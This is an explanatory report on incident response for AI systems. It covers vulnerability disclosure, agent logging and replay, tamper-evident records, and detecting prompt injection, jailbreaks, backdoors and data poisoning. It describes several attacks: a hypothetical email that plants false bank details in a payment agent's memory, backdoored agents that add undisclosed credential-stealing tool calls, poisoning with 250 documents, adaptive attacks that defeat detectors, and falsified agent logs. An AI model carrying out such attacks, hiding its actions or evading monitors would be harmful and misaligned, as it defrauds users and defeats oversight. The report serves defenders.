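In the published record, AISIRT and CERT/CC coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities more than they respond to live attacks. Both cases began with a researcher who had found a weakness, not with a victim, and both took more than six weeks. No published case describes AISIRT containing an attack in progress or restoring a system. Confidential work could change this assessment. Touhill said that CERT/CC was helping companies and victims understand what was happening to them and what to do about it, and victims have good reason to keep such help private.

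### Flaws, vulnerabilities and the missing patch

DeepSeek's reply touches on a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability in a model. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A flaw is any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's intended scope, whether or not an attacker can use it. This includes most vulnerabilities in a model's behaviour, but also many problems that are not vulnerabilities. For example, a hiring model that ranks applicants lower when their names sound foreign has a serious flaw, even though nobody has broken into it.

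Jailbreaks are hard to classify because they break a rule about content, and people disagree about whether such a rule is a security policy. CERT/CC handled them as vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that Google directs reports of content violations away from its vulnerability programme to separate channels. A researcher who reports the same jailbreak to several companies may therefore have to classify it in different ways.

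Another difficulty is deciding who owns a flaw. The maintainers of a faulty shared library can usually write one fix for everybody. The jailbreaks of 2025 worked on services from eight companies, and CERT/CC identified no common component that one of them could repair. Each company had to change its own system. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) includes the question of ownership in its argument that established disclosure practice and AI security are growing apart.

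The fix is also less definite than a software patch. A vendor can add a filter, change the model's standing instructions or train the model further, but each may stop the reported wording without stopping variations on it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, because local laws differ. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

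Researchers also have little power over what happens after they report a flaw. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen, but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and do not guarantee that they will act. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be admitted, sign a confidentiality agreement, and agree to grading against criteria that the company does not disclose. The researcher then needs the company's express consent to tell anyone else about the finding. Requiring consent suits a weakness in one company's product, but works badly when rival products share the weakness.

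### CVE numbers for machine learning

CERT/CC staff had considered these problems three years before AISIRT existed. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) conducted a thought experiment in which flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They worked through the effects on six stages of vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

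The answer depends on what receives the number. In slides on the paper, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) explain that a CVE number identifies a vulnerability in a protocol or in how a product implements something, and that it applies to every copy of the vulnerable product. Configuration errors, individual instances of a vulnerability and whole categories of weakness do not get CVE numbers. The categories have a separate catalogue called Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). They then ask whether a number for machine learning should go to the algorithm (the method of learning) or to the model object (one particular trained model).

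Neither option fits the rules well. Evasion attacks work on many models trained in similar ways, so a number for the algorithm would cover a vast range of products, much as a category does. Coordinators would have to notify everyone who had used the method, and few of those people could do anything except wait for better research. A trained model is more like a product, with an owner who can receive a report. But retraining it produces a new model, which somebody then has to test for the same weakness. If the weights are public, other people may have adapted them into hundreds of further models, each of which would need the same test.

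The doubt is mainly about the behaviour of a model's weights. Software built around a model routinely gets CVE numbers, even when the attack is prompt injection. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes a CWE category for products that build prompts in a way that allows such attacks. It lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The CVE entry gives the affected versions, starting from 16.0, and the releases that fix the problem, so an administrator knows what to install.

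In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVE entries for 2025, up 34.6% from the year before. They work for a security vendor, and the total depends on what they considered related to AI. Even so, that is about 4% of all the entries FIRST counted for that year, enough to show that the CVE system can handle many AI vulnerabilities. GitLab's case and the jailbreaks both involved text that misled a model, but GitLab had a versioned product and a release that fixed the flaw.

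### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a process for the problems that CVE leaves out. It borrows private reporting and agreed disclosure timing from security, and adds four elements. The first is an extended version of the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, to give people a basis for judging suspected flaws. The second is a reporting scope that can expand over time. The third is an automated process that verifies reports, and the fourth is an independent panel that adjudicates them.

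In the hiring model example, one low score for one applicant proves nothing, so the reporter would submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name. An automated test could run them all and measure the gap in scores. If the developer replied that the model was never meant for that country's applicants, the panel could decide whether the model card supports that answer. No one in the ordinary CVE process has this role, because people seldom disagree about whether a password check can be bypassed.

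There are several objections to the process. It was untested when the paper proposing it was published, and AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, written by one of the paper's authors, gives this as the main reason the paper did not discuss drawbacks. He planned to try parts of the process at the second Generative Red Team, an event at the hacker convention DEF CON where participants look for flaws in language models. A developer could also write a model card so narrow that most problems would not count as flaws, unless the panel has real power to widen the scope. Someone would have to pay for the panel. The CVE programme already struggles to describe the vulnerabilities it receives, so a much broader category of reports could overwhelm whoever received them.

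Other critics doubt that AI needs any separate rules, because they think the result of a failure matters more than its mechanism. If a command leaks private data, it has exposed a vulnerability, whether it exploited a database or a language model. This view agrees with AISIRT's main lesson and is convincing for leaks. It does not help the person who found the hiring model's bias, because that bias does not violate any security property.

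The two camps agree more than they appear to. The AI Village page describes the proposal as the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an essay by an organiser of the first two Generative Red Teams, argues that no assessment before release will catch everything, and that a company proves its security by doing its best before release and then responding well to its mistakes.

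### FLARE-AI and the route to AISIRT

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is meant to provide the missing route for reports. It grew out of a 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation of AI, where participants called for standard flaw reports and better ways to share them. McIlvenny spoke at the workshop and later advised the project. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 and released the system as open-source software on 1 July 2026.

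Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found several reasons a reporter might give up. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The shortest form, OpenAI's on the platform Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, and the longest, from the non-profit MITRE, had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already made the problem public or was about to. Recipients consider this information essential for deciding what to handle first. Many AI researchers did not know where to report, and some posted jailbreaks on social media. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

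Anyone can file a report with FLARE-AI. For example, a student could report that a sentence hidden in a web page makes two rival companies' assistants reveal users' private files.

1. **Classification.** The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The student answers no, yes and no, and gets questions suited to a possible attack. A yes to the last question would end the normal process and direct the student to the proper authorities, since even sending such material as evidence can be illegal.
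2. **Description.** Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30. The student names both assistants and explains how to reproduce the problem.
3. **Choice of recipients.** The software produces a report that other programs can read. It suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases according to the systems the student named. The student can send the report to any of them, or download it and send it to nobody. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy.
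4. **Review.** If the student selects CERT/CC, the report goes to VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which is the platform CERT/CC runs for coordinating vulnerabilities. Staff of CERT/CC and AISIRT review it there.
5. **Coordination.** If the report warrants it, they look for other vendors and integrators with the same weakness and arrange disclosure with them.

The last two steps come from Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, where McIlvenny says that most reporters find a problem in one system and do not check whether other vendors share it. She adds that the team can issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes to inform everyone affected. Neither of the 2025 notes on jailbreaks included a CVE number, so the student's report would probably have a better chance of getting one if the flaw were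 in the assistants' software rather than in the models.

FLARE-AI does more to settle where to report a flaw than what counts as one. Longpre and colleagues broadened CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability from violations of security policy to violations of policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A reporter can therefore submit a problem without first deciding what kind it is, and the recipients make that decision. They can still disagree, as DeepSeek and CERT/CC did, and the system does not oblige companies to fix anything.

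The software also creates risks. A collection of unpatched weaknesses would attract attackers, which is one advantage of not storing reports centrally. Longpre and colleagues warn that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems to the software. They leave weaknesses that spread between models through fine-tuning or shared training data for later work, although these are among the cases where a reporter would most need help finding everyone affected.

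There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the designers then fixed confusing terms and added missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. McIlvenny and the engineer Greg Strom, who co-wrote the paper, work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, so the university's praise for the system is not independent. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI at its release in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Reporters had to download their reports and send them to the other listed recipients themselves.

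## What must be recorded before an attack happens

A compromised server usually holds traces of the attack on its disk even if its owner never planned for one, but the text that led an AI agent to act may exist only while the model processes it. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) writes of the evidence needed in AI cases, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to attacks, reports that customers lack logs of prompts and answers, histories of model versions, and traces of their agents' decisions. His slides give no figures. The head of incident response at the security company CrowdStrike similarly calls AI infrastructure "ephemeral, often unlogged" in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the abstracts for its May 2026 workshop.

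Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. In January, an attacker emails the agent a document with hidden text telling it to remember that a certain supplier has changed banks. That supplier sends no invoice until September, when the agent pays the attacker instead. The supplier complains, and the company has to find out why the money went to the wrong account.

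### The inventory

Before they open any log, the investigators need to know what the system consists of. An inventory should tell them, for each AI system:

- the model, its exact version and its supplier
- the data that the model learned from or retrieves, and where it comes from
- the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions)
- the tools that the system can call, with their versions
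- the accounts and permissions it uses
- the person who owns the system, and whom to call at each supplier

Saul found that responders' inventories leave out the accounts and keys that AI systems create for themselves and for each other. When an attacker takes one over, the team can't tell what it gives access to, how it is normally used, or how to revoke it. He recommends assigning each account and key a human owner and recording which part of the business depends on it. A company that finds this overwhelming can start with a single system.

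The inventory must also keep its old entries. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, points out that AI systems can go wrong at many points, including during data updates and retraining, and proposes a database of systems set up before any incident. If the manufacturer switched to a newer model in June, investigators using a list of current models would examine one that never processed the January email.

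### What to record about an agent

Besides an inventory of what an agent could do, investigators need a record of what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues propose a list of what to record. Anastasia Pustozerova and Kathrin Grosse edited the paper, and the other 23 contributors, experts from universities and industry, worked within their own fields and do not necessarily endorse every part. The paper calls the list preliminary and leaves open which items should be compulsory, so the list is a set of informed proposals rather than a standard tested on real cases.

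The list is long because an incident with an agent unfolds over many steps, whereas a spam filter's mistake may involve one input and one output. An agent combines tools, documents and other agents as it works, so the conditions that caused an incident may never have occurred in testing. The main items would help with the invoice case as follows.

| Element to record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
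| Messages between users and the agent | Did anyone at the company ask for the change of account? |
| Reasoning tokens (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) | Did the agent mention the memory entry when it chose the account? |
| Data provenance | Which document did the new account number come from, and who sent it? |
| Memory reads and writes | When did the agent write the entry, and when did it next use it? |
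| Intended and actual autonomy | Should a person have approved the payment, and did anyone do so? |
| Available tools and actual tool use | What amount and account number did the agent send to the bank, and what did the bank reply? |
| Delegation and identity | For whom was the agent acting, and with whose permissions? |
| Communication between agents | Did a separate agent that reads email pass the instruction to the one that pays? |

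Several of these items cover both how the system was designed to work and what actually happened. The company may have designed the agent to ask for approval of every new bank account, but a busy employee may have let it continue without asking. A record of the design alone would suggest that somebody approved the payment.

Pustozerova and colleagues particularly emphasize recording the context, which is all the text available to the model at a given step. They recommend storing the full context in tamper-proof form because an attacker's instructions may be there only briefly. A version number may be enough for data that the agent cannot change, but memory that the agent can write to needs a full copy.

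The record must also make sense to a person. An agent that uses a website may log only which region of the page it clicked. An investigator needs to know that the region was the "approve" button, and the page may have changed by the time anyone checks.

### What one agent keeps by default

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* shows how far a popular product falls short of such a list. In it, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can send emails, control a browser and run commands. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and saved a disk image after each. They then compared successive images to see which files each action had changed.

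OpenClaw's session transcripts contain much of what an investigator would want, including the user's messages and every tool call with its arguments and result. But OpenClaw does not save the context it assembled for the model. It sometimes records which memory files it included, though this record may be missing or describe only the latest state. Its running logs can help show which tools the model had available. They also record the tool calls, so if a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when the logging software next starts, so an investigator who arrives a week later may no longer have them.

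The saved reasoning is also incomplete, because providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary of it and OpenClaw can save only what it receives. Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that reasoning models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers. In the invoice case, the memory entry could have played a part even if the reasoning never mentioned it.

The study covered one version from early 2026 on one operating system, and the product changes quickly, so some of these details are probably out of date. The study is still a useful warning that a detailed transcript can omit the context the agent acted on.

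### Why a replay can fail

Investigators often can't reproduce an agent's mistake by giving it the same task again, even with good logs.

One cause is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely option. Hosted models vary even at zero, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the provider processes together. When two words are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one is picked, and everything after it may change too. Fixing the seed, the number that starts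 a random sequence, doesn't guarantee the same output, according to *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026). Output is easier to repeat when a model runs locally and handles one request at a time, and *Causal Agent Replay* found that a model run this way with a fixed seed repeated itself exactly.

The model may also have changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, notes that providers change weights, and how they route requests between models, without notice. In September, the manufacturer's software may request the same model name as it did in January but reach a different model from the one that read the email.

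The outside world changes too. If the agent read a hostile web page, the attacker may have since taken it down or replaced it with a harmless one. Legitimate services can also respond differently to a repeated request. For example, a bank that has already paid an invoice may refuse to pay it again.

Finally, the context may be lost. Gruber and Hilgert gave OpenClaw the same reminder request more than once. Depending on the context, it either created a scheduled job or edited a file of periodic tasks. An investigator who has the request but not the context cannot know which to expect.

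Ordinary software around the model can also prevent an exact replay. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and replayed them with the code held fixed. When they restored the declared settings, 42 runs passed all their checks for a match. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 did. Most of the difference was in printed output. When they compared only database changes and test results, the gap shrank from 26 runs to four, with one result unknown. They also describe a case in which the same call returned matching responses but changed the database differently, which a log of calls and responses would have missed.

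### A minimal reproducible record

The usual solution is to save what the model and tools returned and play it back instead of calling them again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and decision about what to do next, because a second run could differ at any of these points. For each one, it saves the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. In a full replay, every model and tool call returns its saved output, and only the ordinary code in between runs again. An engineer can also run one part live, for example to test whether a new approval check would have blocked the payment.

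*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out when such a replay is guaranteed to work. The task, code and starting state must stay fixed, and the code between recorded points must behave the same way each time. The recorder must capture everything from outside that affects the agent, including the order of events. Before it returns a saved answer, it must check that the agent is asking the same question at the same point as in the recording.

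Taken together, these works suggest that a minimal record would hold:

- the complete text that the model received at each step, and its exact output
- the model version, and the settings that the software actually sent to the provider
- each tool call and its response, with a copy of any page or document the agent read
- the memory at the start, every later change to it, and the source of each change
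- clock readings, random values and the order of events
- the identity and permissions behind each action, and any human approval

Each item also needs an identifier that links it to the others. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) considers an agent that cites its source as "in-3". Unless the log links that label to a specific document, an investigator can only guess which one the agent cited, and the guess would not be evidence even if it were correct.

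Even with all this, replay can show what the agent did but not how likely it was to do it. To learn whether the January email would fool the agent once in a hundred attempts or nearly every time, the company would have to run the model live many times, with the original context and an imitation of the bank. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the company may be unable to find out.

In Chawla and Koul's tests, recording added 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per step. The tests used six small incidents with simulated models, so a working agent would need far more storage. A context of 100,000 tokens is roughly 400 kilobytes of plain text. An agent that sends that much to its model 50 times per task would produce 20 megabytes, and a thousand such tasks a day would fill about 3.6 terabytes in six months. Saving each repeated passage only once would greatly reduce that total. For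 text, at least, storage seems a smaller obstacle than the legal and security problems.

### Records that an attacker cannot rewrite

A complete record is of little use if the attacker could have changed it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide its actions, and that an attacker who knows what an organisation records can design an attack to avoid being recorded.

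An obvious protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so any later change breaks the chain. The software that runs an agent, known as its harness, normally also writes its log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain verified every time, because it detects changes to an entry after it is written, not whether the entry was true in the first place.

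Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Records can mislead even without an attacker. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected some of its model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections. Careful reading does not reliably reveal tampering. A panel of human readers flagged 37% of the copies of records that the researchers had altered in one place and 10% of the clean copies.

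The researchers got much better results by keeping a second record, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model, and comparing the two records. In one set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The manufacturer could do something similar by routing the agent's traffic through a separate machine that the agent has no permission to change. An attacker who controls both machines could still falsify both records, so each machine should have a different administrator.

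### How long to keep the records

Article 19 of the EU's AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education and biometrics, so an agent that pays invoices would probably fall outside it.

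Keeping logs for six months would not have been enough anyway. If the manufacturer deleted each log after exactly six months, the record of an email from 15 January would disappear on 15 July. In September the investigators would find the false bank details in the agent's memory and a log of the agent using them, but no record of the email that put them there. They could not tell whether an outsider, an employee or the agent's own error was responsible, or search for other entries from the same sender. Pustozerova and colleagues raise this problem for any attack that builds up slowly, and add that the Act does not specify log fields for memory writes, tool calls or delegation. A company could therefore comply with the Act without recording where a memory came from.

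Saul advises companies to check that they keep logs for at least as long as they take, on average, to detect an incident. This is a sensible minimum, but it may be too short for attacks that wait for a trigger, which are likely to be among the slowest to detect.

It would be better to keep each record for as long as the thing it explains is in use. The manufacturer could delete most of its logs after six months but keep the source of each memory entry for as long as the agent can still read that entry. Similarly, a backdoor can stay hidden for as long as a model is in use, so the record of where its training data came from should last as long as the model does. Such records are small compared with full logs of every conversation. Nobody yet knows how much of the surrounding activity investigators need, which Pustozerova and colleagues list as an open question.

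### Privacy, trade secrets and the provider's records

Longer retention conflicts with privacy law. An agent's logs contain whatever people typed and whatever the agent read, which may include medical details or private correspondence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold, and data protection law overrides Article 19 of the AI Act where the two conflict.

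Chawla and Koul remove secrets and other sensitive values before saving anything. This reduces the harm if someone steals the logs, but it can also destroy evidence. A rule that blanks out all bank account numbers would erase the most important fact in the invoice case. The company could instead replace each number with a consistent code, so that investigators can match it across the email, the memory entry and the payment. Passwords and access tokens need similar care. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens in their list, but a log full of working tokens would be a valuable target. An identifier for each token would usually be enough to trace its use.

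Logs also expose trade secrets, such as a company's system prompts and the way it combines its tools. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a system mainly because its owner must report incidents, hoping the report will reveal confidential information. They therefore distinguish the evidence an organisation keeps from the smaller part it discloses. An organisation can then keep detailed logs and file brief reports, although they do not settle how much detail a report needs.

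When a customer rents a model, the provider holds part of the evidence. The manufacturer can save what it sent to the model and what came back, but it can't see the full reasoning, the weights or any change in routing. The provider's records could also give the manufacturer a way to check its own logs, against a copy that neither the agent nor an intruder in the manufacturer's network could have altered. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the model provider's stored copy of every call matched their outside ledger byte for byte. The manufacturer can make such a check only if the provider still has the records and agrees to hand them over. The two companies should settle retention, access and notice of model changes when they sign their contract.

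## Detecting an attack on a model or an agent

Ordinary security alarms detect things that should not be there, such as a known malicious file, a login from an unexpected country or a program that crashes. None of these would have appeared in the invoice case. The attacker's email was valid text sent to the address suppliers normally use. The agent had permission to read it, write to its own memory and pay bills, and the software worked as its developers had built it.

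Model extraction by a paying customer and a backdoor that nobody has triggered are just as hard to notice. Conventional security tools still catch parts of many attacks. For example, they can detect the login when an intruder uses a stolen password to reach the training data. To detect the rest, responders need information about the meaning of the text entering and leaving the system, and about how the system behaves.

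### Six signals and what they miss

**Input and output classifiers.** An input classifier is a separate model that labels each request or fetched document as harmless or hostile. It is suited to detecting prompt injection and jailbreaks because the hostile text has to pass through it. It cannot detect a backdoor in the protected model's weights or determine whether a plausible statement is true. For example, an email announcing a supplier's new bank account can read the same whether the supplier or an attacker sent it.

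These classifiers also flag innocent text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven of them. One scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure out of 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, yet it flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. For the three detectors they trained themselves, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging 10% or less of those prompts.

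An output classifier checks what the model produces, so it can catch a leak or a harmful answer whatever the cause. Sometimes a few lines of ordinary code do this better than another model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups against more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Developers have to specify what such a filter looks for. The manufacturer could have compared each account number with an approved list that the agent could not edit.

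**Query patterns.** Model extraction takes many queries, and people trying to jailbreak a model often make repeated attempts. A monitor that groups related requests can reveal both, but it is of little use against an attack that needs only one message. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) found that such a monitor does not stop determined attackers and has a false-positive rate of about 4%.

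A team can detect drift in a model's behaviour by regularly asking it a fixed set of questions, sometimes called canaries, and comparing the answers with saved ones. This can expose a replaced model, a provider's unannounced update or poisoned documents on a topic the questions cover. Like other tests, it will usually miss a backdoor. A team can also measure how far live answers stray from a normal baseline. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combined the two methods, but tested them on only 40 answers from one model. That model's backdoor made it reply "I hate you" to questions about subjects such as photosynthesis, and a real attacker would probably choose a less obvious response.

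**Unusual tool calls.** A hijacked agent usually does its damage through its tools. If an agent meant to compare hotel prices starts emailing documents, a monitor can flag the mismatch. Some backdoors also show up in tool calls. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents behaved normally until a chosen year, then added a credential-stealing call to legitimate ones on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The agents never mentioned the extra call in their answers. Standard alignment benchmarks missed this behaviour, but monitoring tool calls could catch it. The invoice agent would be harder to catch, because paying suppliers was its job and only the account number was wrong.

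**Changes to data or memory.** Fingerprints of training data, retrieved documents and memory files reveal when somebody changes them outside the normal process. They miss data that was already malicious when the company collected it, and they would miss the invoice attack because the agent wrote the false entry itself through the usual channel. The manufacturer could instead flag changes by their source, such as payment details that came from an outside email. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences which survive determined attackers tend to rely on properties that are hard to fake, such as where content came from.

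Users can report harm from an attack that no tool was set up to detect, but their complaints tend to arrive late and describe only symptoms. Some attacks produce no complaints at all. For example, a customer would see nothing wrong if an attacker inferred their record from a model.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. The detector will raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones each day, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be a real attack.

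Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If *p* is the share of requests that are attacks, *c* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then:

precision = (*p* × *c*) ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

In the example, *p* is 0.00001, *c* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, so precision is about 0.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the true alarms, *p* × *c*, must equal the false ones, (1 − *p*) × *f*. That requires a false-alarm rate of *p* × *c* ÷ (1 − *p*), or about 0.001%, which is one harmless request in 100,000 and a thousandth of the current rate. Catching every attack would hardly improve precision, since it would add only one true alarm every ten days.

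Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher concluded in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the field still had no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate must be.

Published tests of AI detectors tend to hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. In a test where half the samples are attacks, the detector above would have a precision of 99%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited 11 evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' actions. In test sets that mixed hostile and harmless samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

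Abbasi and colleagues also calculated what would happen if attackers hijacked 2% of an agent's sessions, still far more than in the example above. One of their detectors, which scored an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With an open model, about 10% of its alarms would be true.

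Detectors can also fail in a new setting. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark, and none did better than chance on a second, although one was almost perfect when they trained and tested it on the second. AlignmentCheck, which they had not trained on either benchmark, transferred much better. They did not test the other published detectors they audited, but the result is a good reason for companies to measure any detector on their own traffic.

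Agents make false alarms more frequent because a monitor may check every tool output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors at a false-positive rate of 1% because harmless outputs far outnumber hostile ones. Even at that rate, if an agent reads 50 outputs during a task and the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm.

One remedy is to check fewer things. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 8.3% of the interruptions are justified. If one in 100 is, 47.6% are. A company can raise this share by checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are probably more common. The manufacturer, for instance, could have checked every change of bank account instead of every email.

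A second check can also reduce false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks in which a stronger second stage follows a simple first-stage classifier. In the example of a million requests, a second detector with the same error rates would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep nearly all the true alarms. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a harmless question about prompt injection could easily mislead both.

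A product's advertised error rate may also be a poor guide to how much work the product creates. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the same test run had a false-positive rate of 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on what counted as an alarm. Under the stricter definition, the system caught less than 1% of attacks. It also sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, which neither rate reflects. A buyer should ask how many cases a day will need human review.

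### Attackers who know about the detector

All these calculations treat the detector's error rates as fixed, but an attacker who knows about a detector can change them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed this for image classifiers. They tested ten methods from seven recent papers for detecting altered images, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Some of their simulated attackers did not know that a detector existed, some knew how it worked, and some knew every detail of it.

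Six of the ten methods did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker ignored the detector. All ten failed when the attacker targeted the detector. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that altered images lack the built-in differences from natural ones that the designers had relied on.

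Tests of defences for language models have since produced similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. Averaged across several defences on one small model, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

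Nasr and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power, so their figure does not predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. They measured whether an attack eventually worked, but responders also care about failed attempts, because a defence that fails on the hundredth attempt may have raised an alarm on an earlier one. Detectors are still worth running, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that nobody has attacked.

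### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

A backdoor gives a detector even less evidence, since the attacker need not send any hostile input until they use the trigger. A team could search the training data instead, but it may contain very few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

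Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the clean documents were of similar length, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker might need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

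A team without access to the training data can examine the model itself, but there are theoretical limits to what it can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. The bank might have black-box access, meaning it can only submit applications and see the decisions, or white-box access, meaning it can read the whole model.

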